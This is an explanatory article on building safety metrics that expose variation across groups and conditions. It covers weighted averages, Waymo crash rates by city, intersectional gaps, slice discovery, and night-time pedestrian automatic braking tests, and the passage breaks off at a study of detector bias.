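# How safety metrics should account for variation across user groups and conditions

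## What a safety metric measures and how an average is formed

A safety metric is a number that relates the harm a system causes, or seems likely to cause, to how much people use it. Examples include deaths per 100 million miles of driving and harmful answers per thousand chatbot conversations. Regulators use these metrics to decide whether to license a product, engineers use them to compare a new version with an old one, and insurers use them to set prices.

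Most of the figures that reach the public are aggregate metrics, which average or sum a system's results over all people and situations to give one figure. An aggregate metric can be accurate and still be a poor guide for a particular person. If a car brakes reliably for pedestrians at noon but unreliably on an unlit road, someone who walks home at night faces a risk well above the overall figure. Disaggregated evaluation addresses this by reporting a system's results separately for each group or condition. A group is a set of people who share a feature that may affect their risk, such as age, skin tone or language. A condition is a situation of use that may affect risk, such as darkness, speed or weather.

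### Harm divided by exposure

The basic safety metric is a rate, r = h / e, where h is the harm and e is the exposure, or the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives road death rates of about one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. Americans drive far more than Britons, so comparing total deaths would mix the danger of each mile with the number of miles driven. Dividing by miles shows that an average American mile is about 2.6 times as deadly as a British one.

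People often compare failure counts without dividing them by the number of opportunities to fail. US regulators, for example, require companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these counts should not be used to rank companies, because a company with more cars on the road, or cars on harder roads, has more opportunities to crash. Its count will be higher even if its cars drive just as well. They say the same of any widely used AI system, since a model with more users may have more failures without being less reliable.

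The choice of exposure unit also matters. If a cyclist covers 15 km in an hour, a driver covers 45 km, and both face the same risk per hour, the cyclist's risk per kilometre is three times the driver's. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by a European Commission expert group, uses person-hours on the road when it discusses cyclists. Hours suit a question about how dangerous it is to be on the road, and kilometres suit a question about how dangerous it is to get somewhere.

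Designers of a metric also have to decide what its numerator counts, because harm has both a frequency and a severity. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen compare the definitions in the main vehicle safety standards. ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury to people. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also includes damage to property and the environment. Both define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

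A metric that counts events regardless of severity can favour a different design from a metric that adds up harm. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) illustrates this with a power grid. A moderate blackout has a 10% probability and would cut supply by 15 megawatt-hours, while a severe one has a 1% probability and would cut it by 1,000. An engineer can prevent only one of them. Preventing the moderate blackout reduces the chance of any blackout from 11% to 1%, while preventing the severe one reduces it only to 10%. But preventing the moderate blackout leaves an expected loss of 10 megawatt-hours, while preventing the severe one leaves 1.5. Crash counts have the same problem, since they give a scraped bumper and a death equal weight.

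### Outcomes and tests

Outcome measures, such as counts of crashes, injuries and deaths, record harm that has already happened. Test measures record errors that could lead to harm. Examples are the share of pedestrians that a detector misses in a set of photographs and the share of test questions that a chatbot answers harmfully.

Outcome measures are closer to what people care about, but the data take a long time to accumulate. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. At the American average of one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.04 deaths over three million miles, so a record of no deaths was almost no evidence about a company's death rate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, passed 200 million miles in February 2026. Average human drivers would cause two or three deaths over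 that distance, which is still a small number from which to estimate a rate, let alone separate rates for day and night.

Test measures are available early, and testers can collect as many as they like in any condition. Inferring harm from test errors, however, requires a chain of assumptions. A pedestrian the system misses is unharmed if another sensor detects her, the driver brakes, or she steps back. The European expert group wanted companies to track both test errors and actual harm, as well as near-collisions, which fall between the two. It listed traffic-light recognition, sudden braking and lane deviations among the functions to score separately.

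*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) uses simulation to estimate an automated driving system's total risk before it has harmed anyone. Recordings of ordinary traffic show how often each kind of situation occurs, which is its exposure. Simulations of those situations then give estimates of how probable a crash is and how bad it would be. For each scenario, the method multiplies the exposure, the probability of a crash and its consequences, then adds the products over all the scenarios. The estimate depends on the quality of the simulator, as the paper acknowledges, and on the recordings containing rare situations as well as common ones.

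That sum covers only the conditions in which the system's makers intend it to work, usually called its operational design domain. The definition from SAE International, a vehicle engineering body, mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. A safety figure for an automated car therefore describes the car only within that domain. If the domain excludes snow, the figure doesn't support claims about the car's safety in snow.

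### The overall rate as a weighted average

Divide the operating domain into conditions and number them with k. Each condition has its own harm h_k and exposure e_k, and so its own rate r_k = h_k / e_k. If E is the total exposure, the share of exposure that falls in condition k is w_k = e_k / E. The overall rate is total harm over total exposure, and since h_k = r_k e_k, it follows that

R = Σ h_k / E = Σ w_k r_k

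The overall rate is the average of the rates for each condition, weighted by the share of use, w_k, that takes place in that condition. The shares add up to 1.

If a car causes 1 harm per million km by day and 6 at night, and 10% of its driving is at night, its overall rate is R = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. If 30% is at night, R = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5. The overall rate is two thirds higher even though the system has not changed. Each extra percentage point of night driving adds 0.05 to R because the two rates differ by 5.

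R can rise even when the car becomes safer in both conditions. If the company improves the car to 0.8 by day and 5 at night while its customers move from 10% to 30% night driving, the new figure is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.06, well above the old 1.5. Anyone who watched only R would conclude that the update had made the car more dangerous. R can also fall without any improvement to the car. If the company withdrew the original car from night driving, R would drop from 1.5 to 1. That would spare people harm, provided the night trips did not go ahead in something worse, but the car itself would be no safer at night.

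Gaps this wide between conditions do occur. Koopman and Widen report that Pennsylvania's fatality rate per mile is about five times as high on its most dangerous class of road, the state highways outside the Interstate system, as on its safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. Two equally careful drivers could have very different records just because of where they drive.

Driverless taxis provide a real example of the weighted average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, combines Waymo's reported crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 with an estimate of the miles driven. Dividing crashes by miles gives the rates below.

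| City | Reported crashes | Million miles (estimated) | Share of miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.37 | 31.4% | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.62 | 40.2% | 2.9 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.72 | 22.2% | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.29 | 6.3% | 10.2 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 100% | 5.6 |

The overall rate of 5.6 doesn't match the rate in any city. It is this low because Phoenix has a low rate and the largest share of the miles. If the four city rates stayed the same but each city had equal mileage, the overall rate would be 6.8, about a fifth higher.

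The city rates are rough because the study had no mileage for each city over those months. It instead split the total according to each city's share of all Waymo's miles up to the end of 2025. This gives too few miles, and so too high a rate, to any city where the service has grown quickly recently, possibly including Austin. The count also does not account for severity. Much of the gap between Phoenix and the other cities presumably comes from the streets rather than the software, but the table is not enough to establish that.

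Test measures are averaged the same way, except that the tester picks the weights. A detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in daylight photographs and 30% in night photographs will have a 7.5% miss rate if 10% of the test photographs are taken at night, and 17.5% if half are. Neither figure measures performance on the road unless the test set has the same mix of day and night as the road.

### Three reasons why risk differs between people

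The three quantities that Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply for a traffic scenario can also be used to estimate one person's risk. Someone's yearly risk from automated cars is roughly the number of times they encounter one, times the chance that an encounter ends in a collision, times the harm the collision does to them. People's risks can differ because of any of these three quantities.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of automated cars 1,000 times a year, with a one-in-a-million chance of a collision each time and a 10% chance that a collision injures her severely. Her yearly risk of severe injury is 1 in 10,000. A hospital cleaner who crosses 2,000 times a year has double that risk because he has more exposure. An eighty-year-old whose chance of severe injury in a collision is 20% also has double the risk, because she is frailer. A wheelchair user whom the cars fail to recognise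 half the time might face a two-in-a-million chance of a collision at each crossing, which would double his risk because the system performs worse for him.

All three have the same rate, 2 in 10,000, but the remedies mostly differ. Better training data for the detector would help the wheelchair user but not the other two. Lower speeds would help everyone, perhaps the eighty-year-old most.

The choice of metric also determines which of these differences are visible. Harm per crossing divides by the number of crossings, so the cleaner looks no worse off than the first pedestrian. Collisions per crossing also leaves out frailty. A miss rate on test photographs isolates the system's own errors, so it shows only the wheelchair user's problem.

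Frailty is one of several reasons some people are harmed more easily than others. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) estimates the harm of a collision with an S-shaped curve that rises with the change in speed, which depends on the masses of the two parties. In a crash between a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes nearly all of the change in speed because they are lighter, so the method calculates separate risks for the automated car and the other party. This is the physical reason road safety work singles out vulnerable road users, meaning people on the road without a vehicle's protection, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

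Performance can vary by condition as well as by person. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared automated and human-driven vehicles in matched scenarios. The automated vehicles were less likely to have accidents in most scenarios, but their accidents were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent during turns. The data mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, so the figures don't measure either type separately. They are still consistent with a system being safer than human drivers overall but less safe in particular conditions.

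The three reasons are sometimes hard to separate. The European expert group remarked that young children are less predictable, which makes a car's calculations less certain. Whether the extra risk comes from the child's behaviour or from a system that cannot cope with children seems to depend partly on a judgement about what a car should handle.

### One quantity or a profile of risks

To judge a system's rate of harm, one compares it with a benchmark rate. For automated cars, the benchmark is usually the rate for human drivers in the same area. Positive risk balance is the requirement that an automated system cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. The phrase goes back to Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which held that licensing automated driving systems is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared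 with human driving".

Later versions differ in how strict they are. Koopman and Widen ask that the computer driver be at least as safe as a human one, and ideally safer. Op den Camp and de Gelder compare it with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle, which is a stricter standard than the average car on the road. In every version, both sides of the comparison are weighted averages, so a difference in the mix of conditions can produce a gap between equally good drivers or hide a real one.

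On one view, safety is a single quantity, expected total harm, and positive risk balance is the right kind of test. A death counts the same whoever dies and wherever it happens, so a system that lowers the total is safer, and a breakdown by group is useful mainly for finding where to lower it further. On another view, safety is a profile of risks, each of which must be acceptable in its own right. Koopman and Widen take this view in their paper on definitions, where safety means satisfying a set of constraints, only one of which limits total risk. The European expert group likewise asked that total harm not rise and that no category of road user end up worse off. The two views often lead to the same judgment of a system, but they differ on a hypothetical case from Koopman and Widen in which total road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. If there were 100 deaths a year to begin with,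 20 of them pedestrians, there would be 50 afterwards, 40 of them pedestrians, and deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10. The roads would be twice as safe on the first view, but on the second the system would have failed pedestrians through a risk transfer, meaning that total harm fell while harm to some group rose.

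## Choosing the groups and conditions to measure

A disaggregated evaluation can only show differences between groups and conditions that someone thought to separate. Without a method for choosing them, evaluators tend to use whatever columns their dataset already has. It is better to start from how the harm happens. The evaluator lists the steps that lead to an injury and the features of people and situations that could change each step. She then combines the features into cells, such as children on unlit roads, and keeps the cells that are frequent, that lead to severe harm or that involve a group the law protects from discrimination. Finally, she searches the test results for failures that her list does not cover.

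A pedestrian crossing a road at night makes a good worked example because American records of such deaths are detailed.

### Listing the features that matter

A car injures a pedestrian only when the two reach the same stretch of road at the same time, the driver or sensors detect the person too late, the car fails to stop, and the impact is hard enough to injure.

Darkness mainly affects detection. The National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025) analyses US road deaths from 2010 to 2020 and reports that 74% of pedestrian deaths happened in the dark. About 22% of walking trips start between 6 pm and 6 am, so a walk at night seems about ten times as likely to end in death as a walk by day. The estimate is rough, because a walk at 5.30 pm in December counts as daytime in the travel survey and as darkness in the death records.

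A faster car needs more distance to stop and hits harder, since kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A companion guide, the National Academies' *Strategies to Improve Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025), puts the chance of avoiding serious injury or death at about 90% when cars travel at 20 mph or less. About 56% of the deaths in the dark happened on roads with limits of 35 to 50 mph, and only 14% on roads with limits of 30 mph or lower. The faster roads are often wide main roads, so the speed limit can stand in for road type if the list of conditions gets long.

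Alcohol affects how people move and perhaps where they cross. Among pedestrians killed in the dark for whom police recorded whether they had been drinking, about 44% had been.

Only about 2% of the people who died in the dark were under 15, but few children are out at night, so the small count is a poor reason to leave them out. Clothing and disability belong on the list whatever the death figures show, because they can affect detection. Dark clothes give little contrast against an unlit road, and a detector trained mostly on people on foot may not recognise someone in a wheelchair.

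Over eleven years, 43 Native Americans per 100,000 died as pedestrians at night, compared with 11 white Americans. According to the National Academies guide, demographic traits don't cause this risk directly but are associated with things that do, such as fast roads through poorer neighbourhoods, night work and not owning a car. Skin tone could affect detection, but the evidence for human drivers is mixed. Drivers in a simulator took longer to detect pedestrians with darker skin, while other research found no such effect on real roads. Detector tests should therefore record skin tone, and road planners should look at race and neighbourhood.

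### Why single features are not enough

Crossing even a short list produces a lot of cells. Two levels each of lighting, lane count, clothing, skin tone, rain and wheelchair use, with three bands each of speed and age, give 576. It is tempting to report each feature separately instead, but doing so can conceal a serious failure. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 10,000 pedestrians and gets these invented results:

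| | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 6,000 | 300 | 5% |
| Adults in the dark | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| Children by day | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| Children in the dark | 100 | 25 | 25% |

The detector misses a quarter of children in the dark, but its miss rates look similar across groups when testers measure age and lighting separately. By age, the miss rate is 5.0% for adults and 5.2% for children. By lighting, it is 4.7% in daylight and 5.6% in the dark.

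*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a disparity that is hidden when race and gender are measured separately. Half of a population is black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each half, and a classifier gives a positive decision only to black men and white women. Each race and each gender has a 50% positive rate, but no black women or white men get a positive decision. The problem seems to be common in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up in which standard methods for making classifiers fair often achieved parity on single attributes but left large gaps for combinations of them.

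Kearns and colleagues propose checking every group in a large family that the auditor defines in advance. For each group, let α be its share of the population and β the gap between its rate and the overall rate. The system passes if α × β ≤ γ for every group, where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses.

Multiplying a group's gap β by its share α makes large gaps in small groups look minor. In the detector example, the overall miss rate is 5.0%. Children in the dark have a gap of 20 percentage points and a share of 1%, so the product is 0.002. Pedestrians in the dark as a whole have a gap of only 0.6 points but a share of 31%, so the product is also about 0.002. Kearns and colleagues include the weight because nobody can estimate the rate of a tiny group reliably. That is a sound statistical reason, but few safety engineers would consider the two gaps equally worrying. It seems better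 to report β on its own as well, at least for groups the evaluator has already decided to protect.

Checking every group is also computationally hard. With d yes-or-no features there are 2^d combinations, or over a million for 20 features. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can find the violations in every case. Their proof also suggests a practical approach, in which the auditor trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from the protected features alone. If it predicts better than chance, it has identified a group that the system treats differently. This often works on real data but isn't guaranteed to.

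### Searching for failures nobody listed

All 576 cells come from features that someone thought of. A system may also fail on a subset hidden inside a broader category. Researchers call this problem hidden stratification. Any subset of the data is a slice, and the automated search for slices where a system fails is called slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subset whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set margin and whose members are as similar as possible. Without the similarity requirement, a search could return all the errors, which would not show what had gone wrong.

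*VISLIX* (2025) describes two ways to search for groups with high error. One searches combinations of recorded labels, such as weather or age. The other works on images without labels. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. An algorithm then groups images that have similar embeddings and on which the tested model makes errors. Domino, a well-known method of the second kind, uses embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then finds a phrase to describe each group.

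People can still draw the wrong conclusion from a slice. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which an object detector had often missed a giraffe, a train or some other object. Each student described the kind of photograph on which the detector did badly. A description counted as correct if the detector's accuracy on other photographs that fitted it was at least 20 points below average. Students were right 35% of the time when they saw a random selection of errors, 49% when they saw slices from a method called PlaneSpot, and 73% when they saw slices from another method, Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

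Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs in a slice. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the failures within a group. A slice may contain mostly broccoli on pizza because the algorithm selected the pizza photographs that the detector got wrong, even if the detector gets most pizza photographs right. The students also often disagreed, and all three who saw the same slice gave the same description only a quarter of the time.

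Later work has tried to make the results easier to interpret. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start from features that safety experts have listed, use CLIP to label each image with them, and search for slices, defined by one or two features, where the model performs badly. In a model for detecting pedestrians from a car, the worst slice held 14% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 22%, nearly four times the average. Occlusion, clothing colour and skin colour appeared repeatedly in the descriptions of weak slices. The results are easier to understand, but the method cannot find a weakness in a feature that isn't on the list.

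Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, argue that when a separate language model describes a slice, the description may have little to do with why the system failed. Their method works on systems that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then base their answer on those concepts. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers and groups errors by them. They report that it recovers known biases better than earlier methods. Most deployed systems don't have this structure, so the method can't be used on them.

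*GH-ESD* (2025) scores how strongly each object fits a hypothesis instead of using a yes-or-no boundary. It then looks for error that rises with the score. This suits a feature like darkness, which comes in degrees.

### Problems with labelling groups

An evaluator may not be allowed to collect the group labels she needs. European Union data protection law, for instance, prohibits processing data on ethnic origin or health unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. She can recruit volunteers for staged tests and ask them about their age or disability. She can also record the physical feature that affects the step being measured, such as height, walking speed or how much light a coat reflects.

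Guessing the labels from images avoids having to ask people but introduces errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked CLIP's labels by hand, using 60 images per attribute in each of three datasets. When CLIP labelled a pedestrian as young, it was right 69%, 56% and 42% of the time in the three datasets. Its "adult" labels were right at least 95% of the time. Such mistakes make the measured gap between groups smaller than the real one. If a detector misses 25% of children and 5% of adults, and only 42% of the people labelled as children are children, the measured miss rate for children will be about 13%.

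A measured failure rate can be corrected if we know how often the labels are wrong. In a set of celebrity photographs with reliable labels, a model failed to recognise 69% of women in hats as people. With CLIP's labels, the measured rate was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The correction assumes that the labelling model's mistakes are unrelated to the errors of the system under test, but the researchers found that this isn't always true. For example, both might miss a blurred figure on a dark road. The researchers also left out the pedestrians who took up the fewest pixels, partly because even people couldn't label them reliably.

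A broad category can hide a high risk to one group within it. US research often combines Asian Americans with Pacific Islanders, although their rates of pedestrian death at night were 5 and 82 per 100,000 respectively. Because there are far more Asian Americans, the combined rate would be about 7. A census category from one country may also have no counterpart in another, whereas a height in centimetres or a skin tone on a fixed colour scale means the same everywhere.

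The last problem is choosing groups after seeing the results. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Searching through many cells will also turn up some that look bad by chance, and *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing software built on language models, notes that an exhaustive search can produce a large number of slices. The evaluator should write down her cells before testing and check anything the search finds on new data before adding it to the list. She should also keep the list from one version of the system to the next because, as Responsible AI Tracker's *Basics of Disaggregated Analysis* explains, an update that improves overall accuracy can still make results worse for some groups.

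### The cells for a night crossing

The table applies the procedure to an automated taxi that works in cities. Every cell covers dark conditions, and the percentages are shares of US pedestrian deaths in the dark. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about some of the choices.

| Cell | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, unlit road, 35–50 mph | Keep | Roads with these limits account for 56% of deaths. |
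| Adult, street-lit road, 35–50 mph | Keep | Comparison with the unlit road shows the effect of lighting. |
| Adult, street-lit road, 30 mph or lower | Drop if testing time is short | These roads account for 14% of deaths, and lower speeds leave more room to stop. |
| Adult walking unsteadily, unlit road, 35–50 mph | Keep | Drinking is common among those who die, and a system may predict their movements badly. |
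| Child, unlit road, 35–50 mph | Keep | Deaths are few, but children are small and less predictable, and separate figures for age and lighting can hide a failure. |
| Person aged 65 or over, unlit road, 35–50 mph | Keep | This age group accounts for about 15% of deaths, and older people are frailer. |
| Wheelchair user, unlit road, 35–50 mph | Keep | The law protects disabled people in many countries, and the outline is unusual. Staged tests can supply the data. |
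| Adult with darker skin and dark clothes, unlit road, 35–50 mph | Keep | Both features may reduce contrast, and discrimination law covers race. |
| Adult in rain, unlit road, 35–50 mph | Keep | Rain accounts for about 10% of deaths and affects both detection and braking. |
| Adult on a freeway | Drop if the taxi never uses freeways | Freeways account for 17% of deaths, so a car that does use them needs this cell. |
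| Child in a wheelchair, dark clothes, rain, unlit road | Drop | The combination is too rare to estimate a rate. Other cells cover each feature, and engineers can still stage a few trials. |

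## Testing by condition: detecting pedestrians by day and at night

After choosing cells, an evaluator can look for failures in crash records, on a closed track or in photographs. Researchers have used all three methods to evaluate pedestrian automatic braking, a system that brakes the car when it detects a person in its path.

### Crash records

In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) compared cars of the same model with and without the system, which was optional on those models. She works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Her data covered nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. She adjusted for headlight quality and driver demographics, including age and gender.

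She estimated the effect in two ways. The first compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. Insurers know how long they covered a car but not how much of its driving took place in the dark, so this exposure measure can't be split by lighting. The second, quasi-induced exposure, uses crashes that the system cannot affect, such as being struck from behind, as a stand-in for exposure. Suppose cars with the system have 68 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 of these control crashes, and cars without it have 100. The odds ratio is then 0.68, a 32% reduction. Researchers can repeat the calculation for each condition that police record.

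The two methods gave similar results, with a 25% to 27% lower risk of hitting a pedestrian and a 29% to 30% lower risk of injuring one. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) also gives results by condition, based on a subset of nearly 650 crashes with more detailed records.

| Condition | Odds of a pedestrian crash with the system |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% lower |
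| Night, no street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
| Car turning | No reduction |

About three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, but many of those happen under street lights, where the system does help, so the share on unlit roads matters more than the share at night. In 2020, dark, unlit roads accounted for about 14% of US pedestrian crashes but about 36% of fatal ones. If the system prevents 32.5% of crashes elsewhere and none on unlit roads, it prevents 0.86 × 32.5% = 28% of all pedestrian crashes, close to the 27% in the study. Weighting by fatal crashes instead lowers the estimate to 0.64 × 32.5% = 21%.

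Even 21% is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that the system prevents the same share of fatal crashes as minor ones on lit roads, but fatal crashes are more likely to happen at high speed. When Cicchino estimated the effect on serious and fatal crashes directly, one method gave a reduction of 3% and the other 21%, and neither was statistically significant.

People who pay extra for a safety feature may also be more careful drivers, which would make the system look better than it is. The results by condition are somewhat reassuring, because careful drivers would presumably hit fewer pedestrians on unlit roads too. If buyers' caution explained the 32% reduction in daylight, some reduction should also appear in the dark.

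The lack of a difference on unlit roads is weaker evidence than the reductions elsewhere. If the subset had the usual 14% of its crashes on unlit roads, it included only about 90 such crashes, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Cicchino concludes that she found no evidence that the system worked in these conditions. Unlit roads also tend to be fast, and we can't tell from separate results for lighting and speed how the system performs on a slow unlit street. Still, *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems* (2023), a Swedish study of police and emergency hospital reports, also found no reduction in the number of pedestrians hit in darkness.

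### How cameras, radar and headlights fail

A camera-based system detects a person by contrast with the background. On an unlit road nearly all the light comes from the headlights, and low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so someone in dark clothes may become visible only when the car is close. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, so darkness does not affect it. But a human body returns a weak echo, and the radar in ordinary cars gives a coarse picture, which makes it hard to tell a pedestrian from roadside clutter. Many systems therefore use radar to measure distance and speed, and the camera to recognise the person.

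Late recognition matters more at higher speeds. On a dry road, a car that takes 0.4 seconds to react needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 41 metres from 50 mph. If it first recognises pedestrians 25 metres away, it can stop in time from 25 mph but not from 50 mph. When the car turns, a person on the crossing may come into view late because the camera and headlights point straight ahead while the car's path curves.

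IIHS ran its standard daytime pedestrian test on eight small SUVs on a dark track, first with high beams and again with low beams, and scored them on the daytime scale. One car used only radar. Among the other seven, performance generally fell enough to take a car from the top rating, superior, to the next one, advanced, with high beams, and to basic with low beams.

The radar-only car, a Volkswagen Taos, performed the same by day and in the dark, but it was the worst performer by day. An evaluator who looked only at the gap between conditions would have ranked it first. Results broken down by condition need to include performance in each condition as well as the difference.

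Neither better sensors nor better headlights reliably predicted a car's result. The two cars that did best in the dark combined a camera with radar, but the two with only cameras did about as well as three others with both. The two worst cars on low beams had headlights that IIHS rated good, while a Toyota C-HR beat every other car on low beams even when its headlights were poor. Eight cars are too few to separate the effects of hardware and software, but the results suggest that a buyer can't infer a car's night performance from its sensors and headlights.

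### Reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested whether reflective clothing, which should make a pedestrian easier for people to see, also helps cars' automatic braking systems detect one. They drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 25 mph towards an adult mannequin crossing the road. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, similar to road workers' outfits. They tested with no added lighting and with light towers providing 10 lux or 20 lux, the latter being the level that US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

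The Forester stopped in time in all but one trial. The other two cars hit the mannequin in most trials, and IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives their average reductions in speed on low beams:

| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
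| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips. The jacket helped the Mazda in darkness and at 10 lux but hindered it at 20 lux. For the Honda, the jacket removed the benefit of street lighting. The Honda also slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10, so more light didn't always help. High beams, which the researchers tested only with black clothes and no road lighting, raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

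The cause of these failures is unclear. Reflective material sends light back towards its source, so a driver sitting just above the headlights sees it glow, and strips on the joints move in a way that people quickly recognise as walking. A detector trained mostly on images of people in ordinary clothes may not recognise a set of bright moving lines as a person. The strips might also make the rest of the figure harder to detect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the software too brittle to handle the varied appearance of pedestrians at night.

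Which of the two cars looks better depends on the metric. The Honda did slightly better on collisions, hitting the mannequin in 84% of trials compared with 88% for the Mazda. Averaged over the cells in the table, however, the Mazda cut its speed by 35% and the Honda by 17%. Slowing from 25 mph to 4 mph before impact still counts as a collision, but it removes more than 97% of the car's kinetic energy. The Mazda was therefore probably less dangerous to pedestrians.

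Evaluators could easily overlook reflective clothing because they tend to ask what makes a person hard for human drivers to see. The night-crossing cells chosen above include dark clothes but nothing reflective. Kidd and Spivey's results are a good reason to add a road worker in reflective strips, especially since the dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers.

### Improvement since 2019

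Cars have become much better at avoiding pedestrians at night. AAA, the American motoring organisation, found in 2019 that none of the cars it tested avoided a pedestrian dummy at night. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeats the night test with newer versions of the same models: a 2024 Honda Accord and a 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. These cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs. AAA used the same models and procedure, so the gain isn't due to choosing better models or an easier test.

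The 60% is an average over four cars whose results differed, and it covers only an adult crossing at right angles to a car travelling at 25 mph. The cars were also in unusually good condition. Dealers had aligned their wheels and calibrated all their sensors except the Tesla's, which did not need it. A car with a dirty windscreen or a misaligned camera may do worse.

AAA also dressed the dummy in the fluorescent and reflective outfit that many road workers and emergency staff wear. By day the cars avoided it 95% of the time, according to AAA's press release *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection*. At night the outfit's effect varied by car, from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, which fits Kidd and Spivey's findings for a different set of cars.

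IIHS's daytime ratings had given manufacturers an incentive to fit pedestrian autobrake, but a car could earn the top mark without the system working in the dark. IIHS introduced a separate night rating in 2022. According to its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, none of the cars with an advanced rating avoided a pedestrian walking along the road in tests at 37 mph. Most of them avoided a collision in the lower-speed tests on high beams, but most struggled in the same tests on low beams. Some cars that received no credit barely slowed in several tests with either beam.

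IIHS now combines day and night performance in one pedestrian rating. FenderBender's *Audi, BMW, Mazda, and Subaru Earn Top Safety Pick+ Awards* reports that in 2026 a car needs an acceptable or good rating for the basic award and a good one for the higher award. The 2023 Mazda CX-5 hit the mannequin in 88% of Kidd and Spivey's trials, while the redesigned 2026 model earned a good rating, which is a large change. The rating doesn't show that the new car recognises reflective strips. A combined score also protects people at night only if a strong daytime result can't make up for a weak one in the dark. A US federal standard, which the regulator has proposed to delay, would also require pedestrian detection systems to work in darkness.

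### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

Track tests use a few dummies, so they reveal little about differences between people, whereas a set of street photographs can include thousands of real pedestrians. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs taken from vehicles. Four were general object detectors, which also find cars and traffic lights, and four were designed specifically for pedestrians.

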